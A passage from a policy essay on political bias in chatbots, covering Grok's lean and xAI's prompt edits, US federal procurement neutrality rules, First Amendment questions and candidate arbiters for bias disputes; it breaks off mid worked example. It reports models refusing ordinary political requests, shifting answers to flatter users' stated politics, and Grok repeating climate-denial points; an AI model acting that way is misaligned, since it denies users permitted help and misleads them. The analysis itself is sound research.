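Convovo's study of the 2026 midterms, in which Grok mostly picked Republicans, suggests that a model's web searches are another place to look for slant. According to Bot Mutiny, Grok found a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its searches and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also found nonpartisan sources. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 tests without web access.

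Grok's choices therefore seem to have depended heavily on what it found online. That does not show that SpaceXAI selected the sources to help Republicans, because a commercial agreement or a search engine's ranking could tilt a model without anyone intending a political result. OpenAI's model, which nearly always chose Democrats, relied on Wikipedia and on news outlets that have content deals with OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

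The researchers also found invisible instructions added to some of the Grok requests. These don't prove political steering either, since developers add instructions for many reasons. But a tester who uses the developer interface can't assume that the model received only the tester's own words.

### xAI's case for correcting the lean

Musk argues that models lean left because the internet does. "The right doesn't write very much!" he wrote in July 2025, in a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. On this view, a developer that leaves its model alone has chosen to keep the lean, and xAI's changes restore balance. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that Musk promoted Grok 4.20 in March 2026 as "BASED", slang for unapologetically frank.

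The measurements support the first part of Musk's argument, that Grok had a lean to correct. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, one of the political scientists who surveyed Americans about perceived slant in 2025 writes that participants judged Grok the most left-wing model. When the study ranked companies, xAI came second to OpenAI.

Other developers have also steered their models. In *We’re all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta compares Grok's problems with those of Google's Gemini. In 2024, Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. Conservatives who saw this as a progressive company imposing its values had a reasonable complaint.

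The evidence that xAI has corrected the problem is weaker. Some later versions of Grok scored near the political centre on average, but Grok 4.3 treated matched subjects less consistently than the other leading models in the same audit. xAI also made several changes in response to individual answers that Musk disliked, which is a poor way to correct a general lean. It would be better to test the model against a known standard and adjust it based on the overall results.

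Trying to make a model neutral also risks false balance. In May 2025 Grok began repeating arguments against mainstream climate science, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. Grok's output attributed this to xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral. That explanation is unreliable because it came from the model, but the result resembled the BBC's mistake with Lord Lawson.

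### Leaning and steering

A model leans if its answers tend to favour one side, whatever the cause. A developer steers a model if it decides which conclusion the model should reach on a contested question and changes the model to reach it. Correcting a lean also requires a deliberate political decision, so intention alone doesn't distinguish correction from steering.

Suppose Grok gave the case against requiring photo identification twice as much space as the case for it. xAI could tell it to cover both cases in equal depth. That would be a correction, because the same instruction would help the other side if Grok leaned the other way. Telling Grok to conclude that the requirement is necessary would be steering.

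The instruction about politically incorrect claims falls in between. It doesn't specify a conclusion, and it could apply to a well-supported claim that offends conservatives. But xAI introduced it after Musk objected to a left-leaning answer, and "politically incorrect" usually describes views that offend the left. The change in Grok's answer from misinformation to fertility looks much more like steering, because Musk rejected Grok's first answer to a question of judgement and Grok then gave Musk's answer.

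A developer that says its model is neutral is claiming that it has no political bias, deliberate or not, since users get the same slanted answer either way. A promise not to bias the model on purpose rules out only deliberate bias, which outsiders can seldom prove. The US government's ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgements in the models it buys is hard to enforce for the same reason.

Steering also damages a developer's credibility more than a political lean of the same size. Testers can measure a stable lean, and users can allow for it, but an owner can change answers he dislikes at any time, including the day after an audit or the week before an election.

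DiResta argues that models will always carry their owners' values and that owners should stop hiding those values. Disclosure would let users decide whether to trust Grok, but it would not make a steered model neutral. xAI could honestly sell a chatbot that reflected Musk's politics if it disclosed this and stopped calling the chatbot neutral.

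## The US government's neutrality rule for the AI it buys

A developer that steers its model politically risks losing its users' trust and, since December 2025, a federal contract. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending for the White House, sent them instructions in December. The rule does not cover chatbots that companies sell to the public. Trump wrote in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" those.

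### What the order and the memo require

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

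The second is ideological neutrality. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

DEI is the only dogma the order names. The order defines it to include distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating on the basis of either, which hardly anyone would defend in a chatbot. The definition also includes incorporating concepts that Americans argue about, such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism". Psychologists have studied unconscious bias for decades and still dispute how much it affects behaviour. A model that summarised their research fairly would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but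 an official could still accuse it of incorporating DEI.

Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first model's pictures were plainly inaccurate, and the second model would fail any test with paired prompts, so the complaint has some basis. But all three examples are of left-leaning bias, and a vendor could easily conclude that the administration cares most about that kind.

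Russell Vought, OMB's director, dropped the reference to DEI when he restated the principle. His memorandum M-26-04 (Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*) refers only to "ideological dogmas" and gives no example. This wording is fairer, because a nationalist or libertarian dogma would count too. It is also vaguer, so each administration can decide for itself what counts as a dogma. The current administration has already named DEI as one in the order, which remains in force.

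### Two qualifiers

The word "intentionally" excludes a political lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text. The ban would cover something like xAI's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, if an agency could show that the company added it on purpose.

The qualifier can also penalise the more careful developer. An unsympathetic official could cite the list of traits that Anthropic wrote and disclosed for Claude as evidence of an intentional ideological judgement. A developer that did nothing about a larger political lean in its model would have no such list to disclose.

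However, "intentionally" appears only in the sentence about developers. The sentence before it, which requires models to be neutral tools, has no such limit, although "manipulate" usually implies a purpose. An agency could cite that earlier sentence against a model with an accidental lean, and the vendor could reply that the sentence about developers shows the requirement covers only intentional bias.

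The other qualifier permits two kinds of judgement. The first is a judgement the user "prompted", so a model may write a one-sided speech against photo identification for someone who requests one. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar exceptions. The second is a judgement "readily accessible to the end user", which could excuse a lot more. The order directs OMB to let vendors comply by being transparent about ideological judgements, for instance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A company could apparently build a conservative or progressive model and publish its instructions without violating the ban.

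Such a model would hardly be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, and neither the order nor the memo explains which requirement takpriority. Vendors send their documents to the agency's purchasing staff, so the end users, who are the employees typing questions, may never see them.

### What a vendor has to disclose

Vought's memo applies to any language model that an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product. It exempts national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military operations, though it encourages agencies to follow the rule for those systems where practicable. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration.

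Every vendor must supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
- tutorials or similar guidance for users
- a way to send the vendor feedback about answers that violate the principles

This requirement is easy to meet, since leading developers already publish most of the required information. Meeting it also shows little about neutrality, because the card does not have to include a test of political bias. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 seems to qualify even though it has no section on political bias.

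An agency can ask the vendor for more information if its planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that models serving the public may need closer scrutiny. The agency can ask about system prompts, content filters, training done abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo does not set a passing score. It advises agencies not to demand a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that developers guard closely.

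Agencies must make the requirements "material" to payment, which means that a breach is serious enough to justify withholding money or ending the contract. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Under the order, if the agency does so after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the model. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, but the order has no expiry date.

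### Following one complaint

Suppose an agency employee asks the office chatbot to summarise the debate about requiring photo ID at polling stations. The chatbot writes four paragraphs about citizens who lack ID and one line about public confidence in elections. The employee thinks the answer is biased and reports it.

The agency must have a process for receiving such reports. The memo does not specify who reads them, how soon, or what evidence would establish a violation. Suppose the report reaches the contracting officer, the official who manages the agreement with the vendor. One lopsided answer could be chance, so the officer asks for the system prompt and the results of any paired tests. The prompt contains instructions to be balanced, and the vendor reports that the model treated 98% of pairs even-handedly.

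Those documents support the vendor's case, but they do not show whether this answer was biased or whether 98% is good enough. The vendor may also be a reseller that cannot inspect the model. Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can provide depends on how much the developer will cooperate.

If the officer decides that the answer violated the principles, the vendor can resolve the matter by changing the model or the prompt. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract. The vendor could then challenge the termination before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, as in other federal contract disputes, but it would already have lost the business. If the officer instead ignores the report, the employee cannot appeal under the order, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

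Nobody in this process is specifically assigned to decide whether the answer was biased. The decision falls by default to the customer's officer, who may know a lot about contracts but nothing about testing language models. A colleague with the opposite politics might report the same answer for being too kind to the photo rule, just as opposing partisans objected to the same news from Beirut. The memo gives the officer no method for choosing between the two complaints.

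### Implementation since March 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Several that published contract language wrote the neutrality requirement differently.

| Text | Names DEI? | Limited to intentional bias? | Exception for judgements the user requests or can see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, for encoded judgements | Yes |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | No | Yes, for encoded judgements | Yes |
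| General Services Administration, first draft, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, for encoded judgements | No |
| Department of Energy clause, May 2026 | No | Only for partisan framing | Only for requests |
| General Services Administration, final clause, October 2026 | No | Ban on encoded judgements dropped | Not applicable |

The Energy Department's version is the strictest. Its acquisition letter of 8 May, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), contains a clause under which a model may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. An accidental lean would violate this clause, and an accurate answer might too if the clause is read literally. It also requires factual accuracy, but it doesn't specify what a contractor should do when an accurate answer hurts one side.

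The clause is also more specific about enforcement than the memo. Contractors must test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check their compliance every year. If "the Government reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it can issue a written notice and set a period for correction. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, or record the failure in the contractor's performance history, which other agencies may consult. The government makes the initial decision, but a contractor could later dispute whether it was reasonable.

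The letter's one large exclusion, for now, is management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run facilities such as the national laboratories. The department said it excluded them because the rule is difficult to apply to research, and it promised further guidance.

The General Services Administration (GSA) matters more for the whole market because it negotiates contracts that many agencies use. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), kept the reference to DEI and left out the exception for judgements that users request or can see. A model might therefore have broken the rule by writing a speech that a federal employee had asked for. GSA also reserved the right to test models at any time with its own undisclosed benchmarks. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to pass the tests, but a contractor whose model failed would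 not have known why.

GSA published a revised draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft removed the reference to DEI and made a contractor liable for removal costs only if it had received written notice and failed to fix the problem. The draft would also have required GSA to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding against it. This is a sensible compromise on secret tests, because the test questions can stay hidden until the government relies on the answers.

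Contractors still objected. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a trade coalition's argument that companies that only supply or operate a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a data analysis company that offers other developers' models on its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, wanted GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts.

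The final clause took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It is much weaker on neutrality. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgements and most references to the Unbiased AI Principles. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, and must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. If GSA terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order.

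GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. The clause no longer lists the Unbiased AI Principles, but it still requires contractors to provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to them. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the cuts with "Hallelujah". She thought they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

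Tillipman also pointed out that GSA cannot override the president. The order still requires agencies to put the principles into their contracts, so an agency that buys through GSA may have to add the neutrality requirement itself.

The Pentagon issued its own templates on 20 October, more than seven months after the deadline. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory under the covering memo, but each part of the department can adapt the language to the risk of a particular purchase. A vendor could therefore face several definitions of neutrality within one department.

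No agency appears to have announced that it withheld payment, suspended a model or ended a contract because of political bias. The clauses are new, so disputes have had little time to develop. A vendor would also probably rather adjust its model than fight a large customer. If so, the rule could influence products without leaving a public record, much as the FCC influenced broadcasters without ruling against them.

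### The case for the rule

The government, like any buyer, may specify what it wants. A chatbot that answers the public's questions for an agency speaks on the agency's behalf, so citizens of either party can reasonably expect the same help from it. An agency would not keep a receptionist who lectured callers about politics, and it does not have to pay for software that does the same.

Developers who dislike the terms can also decline the contract and keep selling their models to everyone else, whereas an American television station cannot broadcast without a licence. The memo mostly requires vendors to provide documents. Requiring them to show the results of paired tests is useful whatever one thinks of the order's politics, because it gives them a reason to run the tests.

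GSA's revisions are modest evidence that ordinary procedure can restrain the rule. After two rounds of public comment, the agency removed the most partisan wording and much of what was unworkable.

### The case against it

The main objection is that the government is a party to most political disputes, so it should not define which side's beliefs are dogma. The order confirms this worry because it names one dogma, which the president's opponents are the most likely to hold. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that even GSA's final wording could be "broadly interpreted" by an administration with a political agenda, though he thought it left less room for abuse than the earlier drafts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content",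 because nobody knows what an official will consider ideological.

Critics can also argue that federal contracts affect the models everyone else uses. Training a leading model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to build a separate one for the government. If the developer has to retrain its model to satisfy an agency, its other customers will probably get the retrained version too. The government would then have changed what those customers read without passing a law.

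How serious this is depends on how developers comply. Phan and colleagues found instructions less effective than training, but a developer can easily give federal users their own system prompt. A requirement that a prompt can satisfy should therefore have little effect on the public, while a strict one like the Energy Department's could have a large one.

These objections are much stronger against the ban on dogma than against the duty to disclose. An agency could require vendors to publish paired-test results, including which side received the better answers, without anyone in government having to decide which beliefs are dogmas.

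### Could the government require neutrality from every chatbot?

The government's freedom to choose what it buys would not justify a law requiring all chatbots to be neutral. Such a law would also be hard to defend with *Red Lion*, which depended on the government's role in allocating broadcast frequencies. The most relevant precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting how large social media companies could remove or rank users' posts. Politicians in both states had accused the companies of suppressing conservatives.

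The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis without finally deciding whether either law was valid. But the majority reasoned that a company makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges posts in a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of views. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) extends this reasoning to AI developers because they make comparable choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails.

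The extension is plausible but unsettled. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company is still making an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI tool. That doubt is stronger for a chatbot. People at xAI chose the words of Grok's system prompt, but nobody chose the particular sentence that Grok then wrote. A court might protect the instructions but hesitate to protect the answers.

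A company defending itself under a federal contract would want to show that a slant was unintentional, but to invoke the First Amendment, it would want to show that the model's answers express the company's editorial choices. It would not be very convincing if it made both arguments about the same answer.

Courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed the chatbot company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, but declined at that stage to hold that the words were protected speech (Akin, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*). The case then settled (Lyons 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in a suit over a shooting at Florida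 State University, and the plaintiff is contesting it (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Users' First Amendment rights may prove more important than the company's. *The Listener’s First Amendment*, a law review article, argues that courts have put too much weight on who is speaking, since the First Amendment has protected listeners separately for half a century. On that view, a neutrality law would restrict what users could read even if a chatbot's answers were nobody's speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that if chatbot output had no protection, a state could order every model to recognise only two genders.

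A general neutrality law would therefore probably fail in court, though no court has decided the question. A law that only required developers to publish test results would be more likely to survive. The Supreme Court has allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in advertising, but a developer could argue that no score for political bias is uncontroversial.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can demand through its contracts. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could control how the groups spent its money but could not require them to profess its views as their own. By the same reasoning, an agency can probably insist on neutral answers for its own staff, but it would have much more trouble defending a contract that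 dictated what the company's model told the public.

### State and consumer-protection actions

State attorneys general might also be able to use laws against deceiving consumers. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be misleading consumers by presenting such answers as objective. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and punishing a company for its model's opinion looks much like the interference the Supreme Court rejected in *Moody*.

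Other cases concern different harms. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, though the suit does not appear to center on political bias. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects it to show other plaintiffs how to bring similar cases, whether or not it succeeds. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation over false statements by its AI. A judge refused to dismiss his case in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Like Trump's case against the BBC, Starbuck's case does not depend on proving a general bias.

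A state would have a stronger case if it prosecuted a company for a false promise. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a company that sold its chatbot as neutral while secretly instructing it to favour one party could be liable. Vague promises, such as OpenAI's about bias "in any direction", would be much harder to prosecute. The state would have to persuade a court that the company had made a definite claim, that customers relied on it, and that a particular test proved it false.

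## Who could settle disputes about bias in a model

Under the federal purchasing rule, the customer's contracting officer handles complaints about bias. Members of the public have even less recourse. If two users disagree about whether ChatGPT treats opponents of photo identification fairly, OpenAI can change the model or leave it alone, and neither user can appeal to an arbiter, meaning a person or body whose decision would settle the dispute.

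The table compares eight candidates. One of them, an industry-funded complaints body, already exists in social media. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board that can overrule it on individual posts.

| Arbiter | Independence | Speed | Access to evidence | Power to correct | Main way of failing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Hours or days | Complete | Complete | Excuses itself | Two BBC executives sat on the committee that discussed the *Panorama* edit |
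| A government buyer | Independent of the developer, but not of politics | Probably weeks or months | What the contract secures | Can end the contract | Treats its opponents' views as bias | The 2025 executive order names only DEI as a dogma |
| An independent regulator | Depends on who appoints its leaders | Months or years | Can demand records | Fines and orders | Applies pressure without ruling | *The View* stopped booking candidates without an FCC ruling |
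| A court | High | Often years | Can order disclosure | Binding orders | Rules too late, and only on the legal claim | The Sunak case took almost 34 months |
| An industry-funded complaints body | Partial | Weeks or months | What companies supply | What companies have agreed to | Decides single cases and misses patterns | The Oversight Board's rulings on posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not |
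| An accredited auditor | Depends on who pays | Days to months | Deep, if the developer consents | Can withhold approval | Pleases its clients or goes out of date | xAI repeatedly changed Grok's answers by editing its prompt |
| A representative panel of citizens | High | Months | What the organisers show it | Usually advisory | Organisers choose the questions | Both sides gave GPT's balanced answers almost equal approval |
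| Users choosing among models | High | Immediate | Their own answers only | Can leave | Reward flattery | Almost nobody complains about GB News's main evening shows |

The developer could correct a biased model quickly, but it has the most to gain from finding no bias. Users can stop using the model immediately, but they can't see what it tells other people. A court is independent and can enforce its decisions, but few users could afford to sue over a biased answer.

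### A regulator that enforces promises

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy that suggested a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorted its model's answers to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives (FTC, 2026). *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that a company could avoid liability by describing its model's aims truthfully, but the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect.

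Holding developers to what they tell customers is easier to defend than telling them which views are dogmas, but the FTC would still have to decide which answers are distorted. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, points out that all but one of the FTC's examples were hypothetical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that the final policy would advance President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, which is unlikely to reassure the president's opponents.

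A regulator that goes too far can also lose authority. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary food during children's television. The Washington Post warned of a "great national nanny", and Congress reduced the agency's powers, according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026).

### Complaints bodies that the industry pays for

Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020. It selects cases from users' appeals and decides whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. It has let Meta leave up a post accusing a Filipino politician of corruption, and has overruled Meta on a slogan that Iranian protesters use to mean "down with Khamenei". It can also decide urgent cases quickly, as it did with posts about the violence after Venezuela's 2024 election, according to its *2024 Annual Report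 Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025).

The Board's policy recommendations carry less weight because Meta must respond to them but can reject them. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), but that figure does not show how many it carried out. Constantin (2026), in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, notes that Meta funds the Board, so critics can reasonably ask how far the Board would go against the company. Still, Meta has accepted an outside body's binding decisions on individual posts, which no AI developer has done for its model's political answers.

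Canada's private broadcasters also have a complaints body, the Canadian Broadcast Standards Council, which issued a then-record 125 decisions in 2004–05, according to The Wire Report's *Broadcast Standards Council issues record number of decisions in 2004-05* (2006). The ombudsman's office at the CBC, the country's public broadcaster, received 11,096 comments and complaints in the year to March 2026, according to the CBC Ombudsman's *2025-26 Annual Report*. Bodies like these can handle complaints about a country's broadcasters, but ChatGPT could produce far more cases than they could hear, even if it shows bias as rarely as OpenAI estimates.

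Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between social media users and platforms under EU law. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) counts nearly 10,000 disputes from November 2024 to August 2025, of which more than 3,300 were within the centre's remit. The centre made over 1,500 decisions, usually within a few weeks, and more than three-quarters of them went against the platform.

That rate may partly reflect missing evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content the centre needed to review. A complaints body for chatbots would also depend on developers for evidence, because developers keep the conversation records.

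### Accredited auditors

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded an institute to argue that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) put it. That same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent auditors examine leading developers much as accountants examine a company's books. The auditors would have confidential access to training processes, internal records and staff.

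Testers without that access might detect a lean that came from training, but only someone who saw the training could tell whether the developer had intended it. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, make staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They warn that findings can become misleading "within days or weeks", so approval should lapse automatically when something important changes. Under that rule, if Grok's political instructions were edited,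 any earlier approval would lapse.

The four kinds of risk in their proposal do not include political slant, and the industry's own plans do not seem to cover it either. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. It might open by early 2027, support safety tests before release and accredit auditors, according to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The companies could ask the same auditors to check claims of neutrality.

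The plan also has critics. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, uses the history of banking to argue that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. More than 100 experts signed a letter calling for independent oversight of the leading companies, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The signatories responded by setting conditions, including full access, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

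### Asking the public

A panel of citizens could decide what counts as fair treatment. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with Anthropic. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

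The researchers used the voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then scored each statement s by multiplying the share of each group g that agreed with it:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A large majority in one group could not outvote the other. If everyone in one group and 60% of an equal-sized second group supported a statement, it would have 80% support overall but score only 0.60. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so both statements would have failed.

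The researchers trained one model on the resulting rules and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's rules. The public's rules emphasized impartiality more, and the model trained on them showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including age and disability. But the two models did not differ measurably in political lean. Both reflected liberal Americans' opinions better than conservatives', even though the public had asked for answers "as unbiased and objective as possible". So even when a panel sets the standard, somebody else has to test whether the model meets it.

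In an experiment described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, but political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered. The participants only advised OpenAI, which made the final decisions. It adopted some of the changes that their responses suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest.

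Both companies have continued to consult the public. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and views on AI. This was opinion research and gave nobody a vote on Claude's rules. OpenAI has studied the criteria its participants used and rated from −10 to 10. An arbiter could turn such criteria into instructions for graders, but would need to update them regularly. Teams in an earlier OpenAI programme found that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*.

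### Why complaints about single answers work badly

Ofcom could watch Rishi Sunak's programme for itself, but a user who complains about a chatbot has to supply the chatbot's answer. An arbiter can't be sure a screenshot is genuine, and checking it against the developer's records may mean reading a private conversation.

If the arbiter asks the chatbot the same question again, it may get a different answer. Suppose a user complains that Claude gave four paragraphs to one side of the photo identification debate and one line to the other. The complaint would look the same whether the model does this 3% of the time, which is an occasional fault, or 60% of the time, which is a serious lean.

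A model's answer may also depend on the user. Audits have found that models shift their answers when someone claims to be a conservative, and similar hints may build up over weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The arbiter would need all of that history to reproduce the answer. Two users could also complain of opposite slants in the same model, and both could be right.

Finally, the developer may replace the model before anyone rules on it. A developer could release many new versions in the almost 34 months between Sunak's programme and the judgment. Even a delay of a few months can matter. The Oversight Board tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, in March 2026 and published its findings in July, but Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 by April.

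Complaints are still useful as leads. If 50 people complain about answers on photo identification, an arbiter has a good reason to test that topic next.

### Judging many answers together

The test in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a complaints body judging a model by its overall pattern of answers. Researchers sent ten models seven fixed requests about four leaders or institutions in each of ten places, five with strictly enforced laws against criticising the authorities and five without. They repeated each request five times and received 13,524 answers.

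When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. Each group had up to 2,000 such answers, so the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 3 points. It would be about 6 points even if the five repeats had always produced the same result. Chance can't explain the gap among the places tested, but five countries are too few to represent every restrictive government.

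The Board also checked its automatic grading by having two people independently judge each answer in a sample of 390, without seeing the software's verdict. Their agreement scored 0.964 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and the software matched their final decisions 97% of the time. But a refusal is much easier to recognise than a slanted essay, so a test of political bias would probably produce more disagreement.

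The test has other limits as an example for an arbiter to follow. Meta, which funds the Board, made one of the ten models. The researchers also used developer interfaces with the extra safety filters turned off. Lipphardt et al. (2026) found that chatbots' web interfaces consistently moderate content more strictly. An arbiter judging a claim about ChatGPT should therefore test the version that users get.

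For disputes about neutrality, an arbiter could adapt the method as follows:

1. Organisations on both sides write matched requests, and each side can reject pairs that it considers unfair. The arbiter fixes the sample and keeps it secret until the ruling.
2. The arbiter announces how it will measure a lean and how large a lean would count as a breach.
3. Grader models from several developers compare the answers in each pair.
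4. Human raters from opposing sides check all the pairs on which the graders disagree, plus a random sample of the rest.
5. The developer can challenge errors before the arbiter publishes the answers and its decision. A major change to the model triggers a new test.

Partisans tend to see even balanced material as hostile, so in step 4 a disputed pair should count as uneven only if raters on both sides judge the same answer to be better. If a conservative says the liberal essay is better argued, there is less reason to suspect partisanship when liberals agree. This rule will miss some slants that only one side notices, so the arbiter should also publish verdicts that only one side reached.

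### A worked example

Suppose the arbiter runs each of 200 pairs of requests about voting laws five times, for 1,000 comparisons. It has announced that a model breaches the standard if its lean is more than 5 points after allowing for the margin of error.

Opponents of photo identification and similar rules receive the better answer in 180 of the 1,000 comparisons, supporters do in 80, and the other 740 are even. The lean is therefore 10 points towards the opponents (18% minus 8%).

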